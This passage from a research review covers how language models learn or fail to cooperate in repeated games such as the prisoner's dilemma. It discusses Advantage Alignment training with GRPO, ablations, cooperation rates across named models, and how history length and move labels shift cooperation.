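Piche and colleagues then added Advantage Alignment, a method that some of them had helped to develop for small networks. The method still learns from moves that turned out better than usual, but it also counts their effect on the co-player. The weight it gives to the agent's move in round *t* is

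*A*ₜ + βγ *B*ₜ*S*ₜ.

Here *A*ₜ is the agent's advantage, meaning how much better than average it did from that round on, and *B*ₜ is the same quantity for the co-player. *S*ₜ is a weighted sum of the agent's advantages in earlier rounds, with the most weight on recent rounds. β sets the strength of the added term, and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose that β is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, and that cooperating now would lower the agent's payoff by 1 and raise its co-player's by 3. If the agent has recently done well, with *S*ₜ = 2, the weight is −1 + 0.45 × 3 × 2 = 1.7, so training makes cooperation more likely. If it has done badly, with *S*ₜ = −2, the weight is −3.7, and training makes cooperation less likely. The agent usually does well when its co-player cooperates and badly when its co-player defects, so the rule pushes it towards something like tit-for-tat.

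To compute this explicit shaping term, the training program needs to know both players' rewards, although the finished model doesn't.

The researchers also kept a buffer of earlier versions of the agent. In half of the training games, the agent played one of these instead of its current self.

They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct this way with eight random seeds. In the IPD, the agents cooperated almost fully with themselves and with a player that always cooperated. Against a player that always defected, they cooperated in the first round and then defected. Over ten rounds, that lowers a player's average payoff by only 0.1 per round compared with defecting from the start.

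The next table gives the average reward per round in the splitting games, with the first-named player's reward first. In Split No-Comm, the cooperators and greedy players followed fixed rules. Trust-and-Split involves free conversation, so the researchers trained both types with GRPO, using the two players' combined reward for the cooperators.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
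| Greedy with greedy | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Cooperator with greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |

The Advantage Alignment agents lost little to greedy players, while the cooperators lost a lot. They also exploited unconditional cooperators, as expected of agents that still mainly pursue their own reward.

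The averages combine successful and failed runs. In Split No-Comm, two of the eight seeds stayed at the greedy payoff. If those two scored 82.5, the other six would have averaged about 119, or roughly 93% of the maximum. Two Trust-and-Split runs also ended in greedy play. When the researchers used the same settings to train Olmo 3, a model from another family, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

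Piche and colleagues also froze the trained agents and used ordinary GRPO to train a new model against them. The new model learned to cooperate because cooperating earned it the most reward. GRPO can therefore teach a self-interested language model to cooperate when its partner reliably rewards cooperation. In ordinary self-play, the partner is also becoming greedier and soon stops rewarding cooperation.

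### What the buffer of earlier versions contributes

If a varied pool is enough to produce cooperation, the buffer might have been doing some of the work attributed to the shaping term. Piche and colleagues removed each in turn, using three seeds:

| Version | IPD | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without the buffer | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
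| Without the shaping term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the buffer, agents became greedy in Split No-Comm, but removing it made little difference in the other two games. The researchers think the buffer stops the agent from adapting too narrowly to the latest version of itself. Without the shaping term, agents became greedy in every game with every seed, even with the buffer.

That last result comes closest to testing varied co-players with language models, but it differs from the Weis experiment in important ways. The earlier versions all came from the same training run, so the buffer probably filled with greedy co-players as the agent became greedier. Weis and colleagues drew their fixed policies from the full range of memory-one policies, so some kept rewarding cooperation however the learning agents changed. Their games also lasted 100 rounds instead of ten.

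### The mixed-pool test that nobody has published

Alexander Meulemans, a co-author of the Weis paper, made a stronger claim in an interview with VentureBeat, a technology news site. He said that developers can reproduce the dynamics with standard reinforcement learning algorithms such as GRPO. He recommended a "mixed pool" of co-players, which could differ in their system prompts, fine-tuned weights or underlying policies.

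The article describes the original experiment as training "an LLM agent", but its small networks had never learned any language.

Piche and colleagues didn't train against the kind of pool that Meulemans recommends, so their GRPO results neither contradict nor support him. No published experiment appears to train language models with plain GRPO, or any similar method, against a broad mix of learning and fixed co-players.

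Such a test would probably take little compute. Piche and colleagues report that one GRPO run in the ten-round IPD took about six hours on a single H100, a high-end graphics processor. Longer games would take more compute, but the main components already exist: a model, a training program and a set of random memory-one policies.

A useful version of the experiment would include the two controls that Weis and colleagues used, one without the fixed policies and one that tells the agent whom it is facing. If language models cooperated only when the pool included fixed policies and identities were hidden, that would be good evidence for the same mechanism. If they cooperated in all three conditions, the cause would more likely be something they learned in earlier training.

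### What existing models would bring to a pool

A pool could also contain existing language models, as long as some of them reward cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 prompted models in 38 games and measured how often each cooperated after its co-player cooperated or defected. The games used neutral letters for the moves, and the models knew how many rounds they would play.

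The last two columns of the table below give rough estimates of what a player would earn per round by always cooperating or always defecting against each model. The estimates are for a long prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Always cooperating earns | Always defecting earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 2.78 | 1.18 |
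| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 2.51 | 1.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 2.17 | 1.06 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.06 | 1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 0.43 | 1.89 |

A self-interested agent would benefit from cooperating with the first three models and defecting against the last two, so it would have good reason to work out which model it faces. The calculation assumes that each model reacts only to the last round, so it would not fit a model that keeps punishing a defection for many rounds. Affonso's rates also combine several cooperation games.

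Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but the comparison is not entirely fair because the leading models played only fixed strategies, usually once each, while the cheaper models also played each other. Cooperation also changed sharply between generations, falling in OpenAI's small models and rising in Google's Gemini models, so these figures are a poor basis for predicting how newer releases will behave.

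The models also behaved differently in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to round nine and in none of them in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds. Gemini's pattern fits the theory of Kreps and colleagues, in which players cooperate for the sake of future rewards. Claude's suggests either a preference for cooperating or a failure to reason about the last round, and Affonso's data don't show which.

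Replying well to a reciprocator is easier than playing against a co-player that itself anticipates learning. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tests language models against a programmed co-player of this kind in a hide-and-seek game. Larger models did not do consistently better. The Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters scored −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider, while the one with 72 billion scored −13.0 and −16.1. A model trained against this co-player scored 1.9 as seeker but −14.7 as hider when it then played GPT-5.4. Its training therefore didn't give it a general ability to handle a new co-player in both roles.

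### A longer memory can reduce cooperation

The Weis agents needed the history of the game to work out whom they were facing, but prompted language models often cooperate less when they see a longer history. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), models mostly defect with no history, cooperate most when they can see up to about five past rounds, and cooperate less as the visible history grows beyond that. The decline is generally steeper when the models reason explicitly before they move.

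*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) examines where in training this effect arises by comparing three versions of models from seven open families: a base model trained only to predict text, a version also trained to imitate example answers, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played each other for 200 rounds in several social dilemmas, seeing either the last two rounds or the last 40.

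Averaged over six games, the longer history changed cooperation by these amounts:

| Version | Change in cooperation | Families in which it fell |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −1.2 points | 2 of 7 |
| After imitating examples | −8.1 points | 7 of 7 |
| After preference or reward training | −10.9 points | 7 of 7 |

Most of the change came with training on example answers. The further decline from preference or reward training was small compared with the variation between families.

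Liu and colleagues suggest a feedback loop, though they don't test this explanation directly. If one copy defects, the other may defect in response, and a longer record keeps these defections visible. Neither copy then readily returns to cooperation.

The base models' cooperation held up, but that doesn't necessarily make them better strategists, because they responded less than the later versions to both the payoffs and past play. In a game where players contribute to a shared pool, the base models' cooperation fell by only about 3 points as contributing became less worthwhile, while the later versions' fell by about 10. None of these models had trained on the games, so the results don't show what a model would learn to do with a long history if its reward depended on using it well.

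Another test gives a clearer reason to doubt that the models were thinking ahead. The researchers showed the models the same past records and told them either that the current round was the last or that there was a 99% chance of another. In the shared-pool game, a self-interested player should never contribute in the last round, but the models contributed 73.7% of the time when told it was the last and 73.2% when told the game would probably continue. The prospect of more rounds did raise cooperation in a game about restraint in using a shared resource, from 43.9% to 59.0%.

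### When cooperation depends on a word

A player that chooses its moves by working out their consequences should behave the same way whatever the moves are called. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, checked this by changing how they described the prisoner's dilemma to four models. Copies of each model played 50 rounds against each other and gave their moves without reasoning first. The table shows how often they cooperated:

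| Model | Named game, "Cooperate" and "Defect" | Unnamed game, same labels | Unnamed game, "Circle" and "Square" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 100% | 72% |
| Llama-3-70B | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 89% | 47% |

The researchers also rescaled the payoffs in the unnamed game, which leaves the incentives unchanged. The three larger models cooperated almost all the time when the move was called "Cooperate", and about half the time or less when it was called "Circle". The smallest model was affected more by the name of the game. It nearly always defected in the prisoner's dilemma but cooperated when the same choice appeared as an unnamed task.

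Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also examined which answer Llama-3-8B would give if its processing stopped at each layer. With the usual labels, the model leaned towards defection for most of its layers, then strongly towards cooperation, and finally back towards defection. The late swing towards cooperation disappeared when the labels were "Circle" and "Square".

They also argue that the size of the final correction matches how different models play when they reason step by step, but their own results don't support this. Llama-3-70B had the strongest final leaning towards cooperation of the three models they examined, yet it almost always defected when it reasoned first.

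The label seems to give the larger models a strong initial tendency to cooperate, which the co-player's moves can override. When any of them played the named game against Llama-3-8B, which usually defects in that game, both models ended up defecting. Two large models can therefore cooperate for 50 rounds without either having learned that cooperation is beneficial, because neither makes a move that overrides the other's initial tendency.

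A high rate of cooperation in a familiar game is therefore weak evidence of strategic reasoning, and even weaker evidence of learning awareness. An experiment on multi-agent training would need to use neutral labels, measure how much the model cooperates before training, and swap the labels afterwards to see whether the behaviour persists. It would also need to test whether the model stops cooperating with a co-player that doesn't reciprocate.

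The existing training experiments meet some of these conditions. Piche and colleagues used neutral labels, measured the models' rewards from the start of training and tested the trained agents against defectors. Segura and colleagues produced learners with different starting rates of cooperation by changing only the labels of the moves. After training, all of these learners cooperated almost constantly with a shaper that almost always defected, so the labels had little effect on the learners' final behavior.
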